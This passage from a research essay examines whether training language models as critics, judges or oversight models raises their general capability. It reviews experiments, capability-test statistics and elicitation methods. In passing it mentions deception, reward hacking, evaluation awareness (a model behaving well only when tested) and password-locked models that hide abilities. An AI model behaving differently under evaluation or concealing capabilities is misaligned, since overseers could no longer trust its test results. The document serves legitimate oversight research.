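The gain also varied between starting models. All five improved, but the headline gain was by far the largest. Critic training raised the overall averages of two versions of another model, MiMo-VL-7B, by 1.3 and 1.7 points, or by about 0.9 and 1.1 without the judging tests (again by arithmetic). Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gained 1.2 points on 20 benchmarks, and more than half of the total gain came from MathVision and MMMU, a test of university-level problems. ThinkLite-VL-7B gained 0.8 points.

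Training by imitation had a different effect. When the team fine-tuned the starting model on GPT's verdicts and reasons, the model's overall average stayed between 53.6 and 54.4. Its scores rose on image reasoning but fell on perception and charts.

Even with reinforcement learning, the gain depended on when training stopped. Judging and answering improved together for roughly the first 200 steps. Answering peaked at around step 350 and then declined.

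A critic can also score higher by choosing among its own answers. On five benchmarks, the critic averaged 54.9 with one attempt per question and 64.0 when it wrote 128 answers and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. Taking the most common of those answers gave 58.3, and letting the starting model choose among them gave 59.4. The critic's better judgement therefore added 4.6 points, a gain that tests allowing only one attempt would not measure. This was more than the average gain in its unaided answers.

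### Critiques from a stronger teacher

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained critics by imitation. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from WebInstruct, a collection of educational material that is about 65% mathematics. GPT-4o critiqued each answer, and the model learned to reproduce the critique from the question and answer. At test time, the model answered questions without critiquing anything.

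They compared this with three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
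| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Models trained to write critiques scored 3.5 to 10.4 points higher than models given the best ordinary fine-tuning, a gain the paper rounds to 4–10%. They scored 7.2 to 19.3 points higher than the starting models.

These gains could have come from practice in mathematics, knowledge passed on by GPT-4o, or critique itself. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the table gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed. Training on answers that GPT-4o had approved raised the score by 2.6 points. Training on GPT-4o's own answers instead added another 10.0 points, and training on its critiques added 6.7 more. Some of those 6.7 points may come from the critiques being longer, because the advantage over training on GPT-4o's answers fell to 4.8 points when the team used shorter critiques.

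The results were quite different for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on GPT-4o's answers made the model slightly worse, while training on GPT-4o's critiques added 11.2 points. Evidently, a stronger teacher's knowledge does not help every model both as answers and as critiques.

Even the last step mixes critique with teaching, because a good critique of a wrong solution explains the error and how to fix it, which also teaches mathematics. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0 instead of 57.1. The kind of training was the same, so the 5.1-point difference came from the teacher. But 52.0 is still above the 50.4 that the model reached by imitating the stronger teacher's answers, which suggests that critique has some value of its own.

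The critiques did not have to be very accurate. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's and found errors in about 20%.

Critique training also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B outside mathematics. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 31.0 to 39.4, though the WebInstruct training data also covers physics and chemistry. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, its score rose from 0.266 to 0.335. Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers achieved 0.325, so nearly all of that gain would have come from any reasonable fine-tuning of a model that had never learned to follow instructions. Critique training had a clearer advantage on MT-Bench, a conversation test, where it raised the score from 4.79 to 6.49, compared with 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers.

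A later experiment suggests that the critics learned little new mathematics. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of solutions to a single problem. The model reached 42.2%, compared with a starting score of 32.2% under a stricter evaluation. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problem gave only 22.9%. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the critiques probably helped it use knowledge it already had.

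### Judges that learn from answer keys

A stronger teacher is less likely to explain the image critic's gains, because the critic received labels without explanations. Each label had only three possible values, so all 40,000 together contain at most about 8 kilobytes of information. Two experiments in mathematics go further and take their labels from answer keys, so the reward doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

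In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. The models earned rewards only for correct judgements. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

After 1,000 steps, models trained as judges solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the judges scored 21.7 and the solvers 20.2 at the smallest model size, 29.5 and 28.5 at the middle size, and 38.4 and 38.9 at the largest. At the largest size, the judge also used only about a quarter as much text per answer as the solver.

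Matching ordinary training shows improvement only if ordinary training helped, and the main comparison leaves out the untrained models. Chen and colleagues give scores for the smallest untrained model in a separate test, in which each model answers many times and its most common answer counts. Averaging the scores across the four benchmarks in that test gives 23.1 for the untrained model, 23.4 for the solver and 25.1 for the judge. The judge's gain of about 2 points over the untrained model is evidence of spillover, but a modest amount of it.

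*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model directly with the starting model and includes tests in subjects other than mathematics. The researchers started with a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had already fine-tuned to reason. The model judged its own and another model's solutions to problems drawn from a set of 113,000.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained to solve mathematics | Trained only to judge mathematics |
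|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of 5) | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 63.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.6 | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 57.4 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 84.6 | 83.6 | 87.3 |

Outside mathematics, the judge improved on all five benchmarks, by an average of 3.3 points, while the solver lost 0.8 points. These results are the clearest evidence that a critic can improve in subjects it hasn't practised.

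Practice at solving problems could still explain the gain in mathematics. To decide whether a solution is correct, a model often has to work out the answer itself, and reinforcement learning rewards that working along with the verdict. But if practice were the only cause, we would expect the largest gains in mathematics, where the judge gained only 1.9 points. That gain may be small partly because the starting model already scored 97.4 on one mathematics benchmark and 85.7 on another. The judge may also have acquired a general habit, such as checking a claim before accepting it, that is useful in any subject.

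This result comes from one model, and Duo and colleagues give no error ranges. They also note that this type of reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards are spurious. A comparison run with randomly shuffled verdicts would show how much of the gain came from learning to judge correctly.

### A critic as a starting point for further training

Duo and colleagues trained their judge as preparation for ordinary training. After they then trained it to solve problems, it scored 79.8 in mathematics, compared with 76.1 for a model that spent the same total number of steps on solving alone. If this is typical, an overseer could score nearly the same as its starting model and still give someone who obtained its weights a head start in building a more capable system.

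The other experiments had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that learning to judge first raised scores by 1.4 points for their smallest model and 0.6 for the middle one, but lowered them by 0.2 for the largest. In the image experiments, the model trained as a critic and then on answers scored 56.5 with the judging tests excluded, compared with 56.7 for the model trained on answers alone.

### Critics of code and of agents' transcripts

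Most oversight models examine material that differs from mathematics. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correctly judging whether a program met its specification, which they determined by running tests. The programs came from a model that was worse at these problems than the one in training, so the critic had no stronger teacher to copy.

Only 20% of the training was judging, and the rest was writing programs. After this training, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 4.8 points above the starting model and 2.4 above a model trained only to write programs. The team had also used this benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the result. They report a gain of 6.1 points over the starting model on logic problems unrelated to the training.

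The researchers do not recommend judging as a replacement for practice at solving problems, because models trained only on judging increasingly commented on solutions and became worse at writing complete ones. Training a model for oversight might likewise weaken some of its abilities while improving others.

The study closest to auditing involves agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of agents handling airline bookings, retail orders and online shopping. An expert model marked each step as right or wrong and wrote a critique of each wrong step, for instance that the agent had broken a company policy or acted before it had the information it needed. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned to write these critiques but never saw corrected actions.

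Learning to write the critiques made every agent better at the tasks themselves, even though the agents were not asked for critiques during the tests. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, went from 42.4% to 53.2% on the airline and retail tasks. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B had the largest gain, from 24.3% to 54.8% on the shopping tasks. In all eight comparisons, training on critiques helped more than training on corrected actions.

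One of the four agents, Gemma 4 31B, was also the expert, so it learned from its own critiques of its work. It improved from 65.1% to 69.4% on the airline and retail tasks and from 53.1% to 60.4% on shopping. No stronger model was involved, but when writing critiques, Gemma could see information that was hidden from it as the agent, such as the correct actions and the scoring criteria.

In a related version that trained on both critiques and corrections, Gemma 4 E4B's score on the airline and retail tasks rose from 42.4% to 52.1% when the expert had the extra information, but only to 44.7% when it did not. Most of the gain therefore depended on the expert's access to the right answer.

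The design limits what these results show about spillover in two ways. First, the training data included the agents' own correct actions, at a tenth of the weight, so even the critique-only version contained some practice in acting. Second, the test tasks were new but came from the same settings as the training tasks. The agents got better at the work they had learned to criticise, but Zeng and colleagues did not set out to measure whether they also improved at other work, such as programming.

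### Measures that hide spillover, and results in the other direction

Most work on critics aims to improve the critic's advice, so its main results measure how much that advice helps. *Critique-RL* (2025) pairs a critic with an actor, a model that solves problems and revises its answers after reading the critic's comments. On a mathematics benchmark, even a critic with only basic fine-tuning raised the actor's accuracy by 7.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Critique-RL* also measures discriminability, which is how well the critic tells right answers from wrong ones.

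Neither the accuracy of a critic's verdicts nor the improvement in answers revised with its feedback shows how many problems the critic could solve alone. The two measures also don't reliably improve together. In *RefCritic* (2025), fine-tuning on about 10,000 critiques made critics' verdicts much more accurate, but their feedback barely improved the revised answers.

*ReCrit* (2026) distinguishes a model's first answer from its answer after feedback and trains the model to improve the second. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2 to 51.5. *ReCrit* attributes this to better use of feedback rather than to better first answers. The 13-point gain is not evidence of better general problem-solving, because the training targeted a different skill.

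Critic training can also make a model worse at solving problems. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model that already produced long chains of reasoning performed worse after training on the WebInstruct critiques from the *Critique Fine-Tuning* experiments. The paper links the drop to the short reasoning in those critiques, which the model may have begun to imitate. The same data had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19 points, so whether the training helps or hurts depends heavily on the starting model.

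### How far these critics resemble other oversight models

The neuron explainer that Choi and colleagues trained does a very different task from a mathematics judge. It describes what a set of excerpts has in common, which is practice in finding patterns in text, so any spillover should appear first in tests where a model must infer a rule from examples. The explainer also learned by imitating short descriptions that contained no reasoning. Imitation did not raise the image critic's average score, and training on short critiques harmed the long-reasoning model. These results suggest that the explainer's other abilities changed little, although no critic experiment has tested a similar task.

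Transcript auditors are much more like the critics, but how much depends on what they look for. An auditor has to know how to book flights to tell whether an agent booked the right one, and the agents in Zeng and colleagues' experiments improved at that kind of work. But an auditor may only need to compare an agent's claim with a log to tell whether the agent lied about running a test, so training on questions like this would give it less practice at the agent's job.

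Transluce's planned overseer would learn in a similar way to the mathematics judges, but it would train on code and machine-learning experiments, so testers should look for gains in programming and AI research first. They should then test other subjects, because Duo and colleagues' judge improved more outside its subject than within it.

The size of such gains is hard to predict. The largest models in these experiments have about 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest overseers that Transluce has announced. Models that started with higher scores often gained less. The two MiMo-VL models gained about a third as much as Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and Gemma 4 31B gained less than the smaller agents. A very large overseer might therefore gain little from learning to judge, but it would also train on far more data than any of these critics did.

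## Experiments that report unchanged capability, and what they could have detected

The critics described above typically gained a few points on tests outside their training. Other researchers report that training a model for oversight or safety left its general capability unchanged. These findings need not conflict, because a report of no change depends on how small a change the tests could detect, whether anyone looked for gains as well as losses, and whether the training included a step that pulled the model back towards its starting point.

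### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

The experiment closest to this question is in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, a chat model with 27 billion parameters, a second role. As the assistant, the model talks to users as before. As the observer, it answers questions about the assistant, such as what the assistant will do next or whether it lied in its last reply. The assistant never sees these exchanges. Because the two roles share weights, the observer can draw on the computation that produced a reply as well as on the text.

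Training began with about 45,000 written examples. In half of them, the observer saw only a user's prompt and learned to predict features of the assistant's reply. In the other half, the researchers had told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and the observer learned to answer questions about the reply without seeing that instruction.

The observer then underwent reinforcement learning, reasoning before each answer. In one task, it was told how often the assistant showed some behaviour in ten replies, read a description of an edit to the prompt, and estimated how often the behaviour would occur after the edit. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is the measured frequency. An estimate of 50% earns 0.91 when the measured frequency is 20%. The other task was multiple choice, with wrong options based on other models' replies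 to the same prompt, so the observer had to predict what this particular model would do.

Two features of the training limited how much it could change the model. First, the researchers used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. At rank 32, which they used, the update to a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 320,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. Second, during both stages they alternated oversight training with on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs to match the probabilities of a reference model, here the original Qwen3.6-27B. They wanted to prevent the assistant from losing abilities, and to keep it the same assistant that the observer had learned to describe.

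The researchers measured oversight skill by AUROC, the chance that the observer scores a randomly chosen case of the bad behaviour higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Their five evaluations included 1,500 moral dilemmas in which the observer had to tell whether the assistant would have reached a different verdict if the user had not shared their own opinion.

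The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. The assistant scored 0.776 when asked the same questions, and GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read the transcripts, scored 0.828. The observer did best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it scored 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3 at 0.822.

The team also trained two larger models from other developers on the same examples about Qwen, but they reached only 0.684 and 0.647. Much of the observer's success seems to depend on being the same model as the assistant, and the examples evidently did not teach a general skill at spotting misbehaviour that any model could pick up. This makes broad spillover a little less likely, although only tests of other abilities can rule it out.

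### The capability scores

The researchers ran six such measures before and after training, with the model's reasoning mode off and on:

| Benchmark | Reasoning off: before | After | Change | Reasoning on: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 66.8% | 64.1% | −2.7 | 86.0% | 86.2% | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.3% | 82.8% | +5.6 | 87.4% | 85.9% | −1.5 |
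| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 76.7% | 73.3% | −3.3 | 90.0% | 93.3% | +3.3 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.0 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 85.1% | 85.4% | +0.3 | 85.3% | 84.6% | −0.7 |
| IFEval, single instructions | 90.2% | 90.4% | +0.2 | 89.5% | 94.5% | +5.0 |

They conclude that training preserved the assistant's capabilities. The scores are for the assistant role, and the appendix gives none for the observer. The table also has no test of agentic work, persuasion or situational awareness, so it provides no evidence about whether those abilities rose or fell.

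The number of questions also limits what a benchmark can detect in the abilities it covers. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so a change of 3.3 points is one problem. Every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests that the model attempted each problem once. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same model could easily gain or lose a problem on a second run, with no training in between.

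With reasoning on, AIME 2026 could not have shown a gain of any size, because the starting model had already solved 28 of the 30 problems. A perfect score after training would have added only two correct answers, and when two answers change by chance, both change in the same direction half the time.

A standard error puts a number on this kind of luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For n questions marked right or wrong and a score of p, the standard error is

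SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For two models tested independently, the standard error of the difference is the square root of SE₁² + SE₂².

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and with reasoning off the assistant answered 153 of them correctly before training and 164 after. The standard errors of the two scores are 3.0 and 2.7 percentage points, which gives 4.0 points for the difference. The gain of 11 questions, or 5.6 points, is about 1.4 standard errors, less than the 2 or so that researchers usually require to call a change significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 13.4, so the scores are consistent with either no change or a large improvement in science.

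The 2.7-point fall on MMLU-Pro is smaller but may be much stronger evidence of a change. The full benchmark has 12,032 questions. If the researchers used all of them, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points and the fall is 4.4 standard errors, well outside sampling error. If they used 500, the fall is only 0.9 standard errors. The appendix does not give question counts, and the IFEval results suggest that the researchers may not have run the full benchmarks once each. No whole number of correct answers out of IFEval's 541 prompts gives three of the four whole-prompt scores, so the researchers must have used fewer prompts or averaged several runs.

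Even a statistically significant drop on MMLU-Pro would not necessarily mean that the assistant lost knowledge, since its score with reasoning on hardly changed. The trained assistant may instead write out fewer intermediate steps when its reasoning mode is off.

One pair of IFEval scores can't both be right if they were marked by the same rule. IFEval gives a model prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and a prompt counts as passed only if the reply obeys all of its instructions. After training, with reasoning on, the assistant passed 84.6% of prompts and obeyed 94.5% of instructions. Each of the 15.4% of prompts that it failed must contain at least one broken instruction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) counted 302 instructions in a sample of 200 prompts, an average of about 1.5 per prompt.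 Per 100 prompts, then, the assistant broke at least 15.4 of about 151 instructions, so it can have obeyed no more than about 90% of them.

The other three pairs roughly fit this limit. The pair that doesn't could come from mixing IFEval's strict and lenient marking rules, or from a copying error. Either way, the apparent 5-point improvement, the largest gain with reasoning on, should be set aside.

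### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

The calculation for GPQA Diamond treated the two tests as independent, but both versions of the model answered the same questions. Miller recommends comparing the two versions' scores on each question. Some questions are harder than others for both versions, and this comparison cancels out those differences in difficulty.

The net gain of 11 questions could have come about in many ways. Suppose that the trained assistant answered b questions correctly that the starting model got wrong, and lost c that it had got right. The standard error of the change is then

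SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the model gained 16 correct answers and lost 5, the standard error of the improvement is 2.3 points, and the improvement is significant at 2.4 standard errors. If it gained 36 and lost 25, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the improvement is only 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. The published percentages are the same in both cases. Results for each question would show which case is closer to the truth, and collecting them takes no extra work.

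A model and its fine-tuned version should agree on more questions than two unrelated models would, so pairing is likely to help more here than in most comparisons. But pairing removes only the random variation that comes from which questions are in the test. A model's answers also vary randomly, and testers can reduce the effect of this by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

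In Miller's example of a 198-question benchmark, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest true difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. These figures are slightly too high because he uses 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under his stated assumptions. Correcting it gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. Real values depend on how hard the questions are for the models, but single runs of this benchmark would miss most gains of the size that critics showed.

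Ten answers to each of 30 problems provide less information than one answer to each of 300, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Testers should therefore average the answers to each problem before calculating the standard error. The same applies to questions that share a passage of text. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

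Some testers instead switch off the randomness in a model's answers, which makes the score repeatable but not more accurate. A model that was slightly more likely to give the right answer to a question now gets full marks for it every time, while one that was slightly more likely to give a wrong answer gets none, and repeating the question no longer averages out the difference. For multiple-choice questions that need no working, Miller suggests recording the probability the model assigns to the right option, which removes this source of luck.

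The table contains twelve changes. If training had no effect and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 46%. A common remedy is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.9. The fall on MMLU-Pro would exceed that threshold if the team used the full benchmark.

Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a change makes a real gain easier to miss, which is a problem when the concern is that oversight training also raises general capability. Testers can reduce this problem by applying the usual standard of evidence in a first round, then using fresh questions to retest any ability that appears to have changed.

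### Showing that a change is small

A test can find no significant change even when capability has changed. This is especially likely when the test has very few questions, because only a very large difference can then be distinguished from chance.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Testers first fix an equivalence margin, the largest change that they will still count as no meaningful change. They then assume that the true change lies outside the margin and check whether the data contradict this. For a margin of m points, an observed change of d and a standard error of SE, they calculate

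(d + m) / SE and (m − d) / SE

Testers use the first number to check whether the change is above −m and the second to check whether it is below +m. If both exceed 1.64, they can declare equivalence at the 5% level. Both exceed 1.64 when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m.

The margin should be based on the size of effect that matters. The image critic LLaVA-Critic-R1 gained about 3 points on average, and with a margin much wider than 3 points, that gain would have counted as no change. Suppose the observer's researchers had chosen a 3-point margin in advance and run the full MMLU-Pro once.

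With reasoning on, MMLU-Pro rose by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.45. The two calculations give about 7 and 6, so the assistant passes easily. On GPQA Diamond with reasoning on, the score fell by 1.5 points with a standard error of 3.4. The calculations give 0.4 and 1.3, and the assistant fails both halves of the test. The following intervals all treat the two runs as independent:

| Comparison | Change | 95% interval | Significant change? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 3 points? |
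|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | +0.2 | −0.7 to +1.1 | No | −0.5 to +0.9 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | −2.7 | −3.9 to −1.5 | Yes | −3.7 to −1.7 | No |
| GPQA Diamond, reasoning on | −1.5 | −8.2 to +5.2 | No | −7.1 to +4.1 | No |
| GPQA Diamond, reasoning off | +5.6 | −2.3 to +13.4 | No | −1.0 to +12.1 | No |
| AIME 2025, reasoning off | −3.3 | −25.2 to +18.6 | No | −21.7 to +15.0 | No |

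Four of the five comparisons show no significant change, but only one of those four also shows equivalence, and the other three are inconclusive at this margin. With a margin of 5 points, the MMLU-Pro score with reasoning off would count as both significantly lower and equivalent, because the fall is probably real and probably smaller than 5 points.

Showing that two models are equally capable, within a small margin, takes many more questions than most benchmarks have. At an accuracy near 80%, with one answer per question and no pairing of results by question, testers would need about 3,000 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that an unchanged model is within 3 points of the original. GPQA Diamond has about one-fifteenth as many. Pairing could halve the number needed, and collecting several answers per question would reduce it further.

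The capability table includes no equivalence test or margin, although the researchers used an equivalence test to build one of their oversight evaluations. That evaluation checks whether an irrelevant remark shifts the assistant's numerical estimates. They labelled a case "no shift" only when the test confirmed that between 35% and 65% of the estimates lay above the original median, and they discarded unclear cases.

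### Anthropic's check for losses

A much larger set of experiments, released in August 2026, includes a check on capability. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten alignment failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed about 1,600 training methods, tried each for about half an hour on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and built on whatever scored best. This was safety training rather than oversight training, but developers would face the same question about its side effects on capability.

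Anthropic announced that Claude had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". To check this, the researchers used 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the starting model's.

Treating capability as unchanged whenever the two scores' confidence intervals overlap is more lenient than an ordinary significance test, because the intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, rather than the usual 2. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with these sample sizes, the overlap check would miss any fall smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. An ordinary significance test on the same data would have detected falls of about 8 or 9 points.

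IFEval scores fell for the chosen method in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Those five falls would probably have been significant in an ordinary test. The ten cases are not independent, because they share the same prompts and only five starting models, but falls in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K, the method chosen to reduce reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) lowered the score by 10 points and also passed.

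The paper acknowledges that "the gate rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged." Its abstract says that the methods largely preserve capability, which is a fairer summary than the phrase in Anthropic's announcement. The announcement does add that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

For spillover, the direction of the check matters more than its tolerance, because the check tests only for falls in score. A method that added 20 points on GSM8K would have passed, and the researchers would have had no reason to look into it. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten cases, and GSM8K scores in seven. The paper plots the scores with their intervals, so readers can look for gains, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the rises went beyond chance. Applying the same rule in reverse would have been easy, although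 at these sample sizes it would have missed gains below about 11 points.

This asymmetry suits the study's purpose. Anthropic worried that safety training might make models refuse too many requests or become less useful in other ways, and would have welcomed a model that improved at mathematics. Someone who wants to know whether safety work produces stronger AI systems needs to test for gains instead. An equivalence test covers both gains and losses, and testers can set a different margin for each if one matters more.

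Chen and colleagues did test whether training made a model more aware of being evaluated. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and the researchers rejected any method that increased the Opus model's awareness. This would have been a practical choice, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Researchers could use the same approach to reject methods that improve programming or persuasion.

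### Distillation as a restraint on spillover

The observer experiment's training included steps meant to keep the assistant unchanged, a limitation that larger samples would not remove.

On-policy distillation begins with an ordinary prompt, to which the current model writes a reply. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the reply and gives the probability that it would have chosen each token. Averaged over many replies, the current model pays the penalty

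Σ log(p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ))

Here yₜ is the token at position t, p is the current model's probability for it given everything before it, and p₀ is the starting model's probability for it. If the current model gives a token a 60% chance and the starting model gives it 30%, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69. The average penalty is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

Researchers mostly value the method as protection against forgetting. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the web version of the Anthropic study, includes a note in which one of the Claude agents recommends it for this reason. The agent attributes forgetting to drift from the original model and describes distillation as a way to recover lost capability with little compute.

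But the penalty applies to improvements as well as to harmful changes. If oversight training gave the assistant a more reliable way to begin a proof, one the starting model would rarely have used, distillation would push the assistant back towards its old habit. The observer's researchers drew their prompts from the Tulu 3 collection, which includes mathematics, programming and instruction following, and they later tested two of those abilities. Stable scores are therefore roughly what successful distillation should produce, whatever effect oversight training would have had without it.

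The restraint was incomplete, since training had the side effect of making the assistant easier to monitor. Every other oversight method scored higher on average on the trained assistant. The AUROC for asking the assistant about its own conduct rose most, from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same assistant. The AUROC for having GLM-5.3 read transcripts rose only from 0.828 to 0.848.

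*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* offers three possible explanations. The assistant's misconduct may have become more obvious in its replies, its internal signals may have become easier to decode, or the skill of reporting on itself may have passed from the observer to the assistant. GLM-5.3's small improvement is some evidence that more obvious misconduct was not the main cause. If the self-reporting skill did pass to the assistant, then training the model as an observer taught it something it could use as an assistant, despite the distillation. This gain would not be limited to oversight, because knowledge of its own behaviour is also part of a model's situational awareness.

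Distillation constrained the assistant's replies but not the observer's answers. Any spillover into general capability would therefore be easiest to find in the observer role, which also got the practice in reasoning. The benchmarks, however, tested the assistant role, which the researchers were trying to keep unchanged. Anyone with the weights could check for spillover by giving the observer mathematics problems.

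In another run, the same researchers gave the oversight training directly to the assistant, without a separate observer, and left distillation out of the reinforcement-learning stage. They report how well this version oversaw itself but give no capability scores for it. Those scores could have provided a useful comparison, though an imperfect one, because the run also left out the multiple-choice task.

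A cleaner experiment would compare the starting model with three trained versions. One would receive only the oversight training, one only the distillation, and one both, with everything else the same. The difference between the starting model and the oversight-only version would be the spillover from oversight training alone. The difference between the oversight-only version and the version that received both would be how much spillover distillation had suppressed. Any effect of the extra training steps would appear in the distillation-only version.

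A developer who plans to release only the combined version still needs to test that version above all. Distillation may also prove to be a practical way to build an overseer without building a stronger general model. But evidence that oversight and general capability are naturally separate would have to come from the version trained without distillation.

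## Telling a genuine gain from better elicitation

A trained model can outscore its starting model without reasoning any better. It may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program can read it, to finish within the length limit, or to favor a method that the starting model could use but seldom did. To distinguish such changes from a genuine gain, testers need to put as much effort into eliciting the starting model's abilities as the trained model's.

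### The quantity to measure

Let S₁(e) be the trained model's score under an elicitation method e, and S₀(e) the starting model's. The genuine gain at a budget B is

G(B) = max S₁(e) − max S₀(e)

where each maximum covers every method that costs no more than B per answer. A method might be a prompt, a few worked examples, a tool or a vote among several answers. The two models may do best under different methods, so testers should keep the budget and the effort of the search equal rather than the prompt itself.

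Published comparisons usually run both models under one method. If a model's shortfall is the distance between its score under that method and its best score, then

apparent gain = genuine gain + starting model's shortfall − trained model's shortfall

If the starting model ignores the requested format, it scores well below its actual ability, which makes the spillover look larger than it is. Oversight training can also narrow how a model answers, as it did for the models that Ruan and colleagues trained only to judge, and this hides spillover.

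In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers under the current prompt, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. Asking for a professional translation is reasonable, but including the dictionary in the prompt is not. They point out that showing a model lacks a capability is hard, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

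An estimate of G is therefore the difference between two underestimates, and it can be too high or too low. Putting equal effort into eliciting both models makes the two errors more likely to cancel. Testers who try twenty prompts should also use half of the questions to choose the best prompt and the other half to score it, because the top prompt's score on the questions used to choose it is partly due to luck.

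### Prompts, answer formats and token limits

A starting model can score well below its ability if it is prompted poorly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a research blog post, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics, on the 500 problems of MATH-500. An irrelevant prompt raised its score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Researchers who trained this model and tested it only with the default prompt could easily have credited those points to the training.

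Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a May 2025 essay that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the starting model's prompt), which takes almost no effort. The LLaVA-Critic-R1 team ran a similar check by prompting their starting model to reason before answering.

The program that scores the answers matters as much as the prompt. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then tested on other subjects. On one multiple-choice question, the starting model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. Both were right, but a scoring program that reads only the box marked the first one wrong. Over 500 science questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6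 points, while one that accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not, measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

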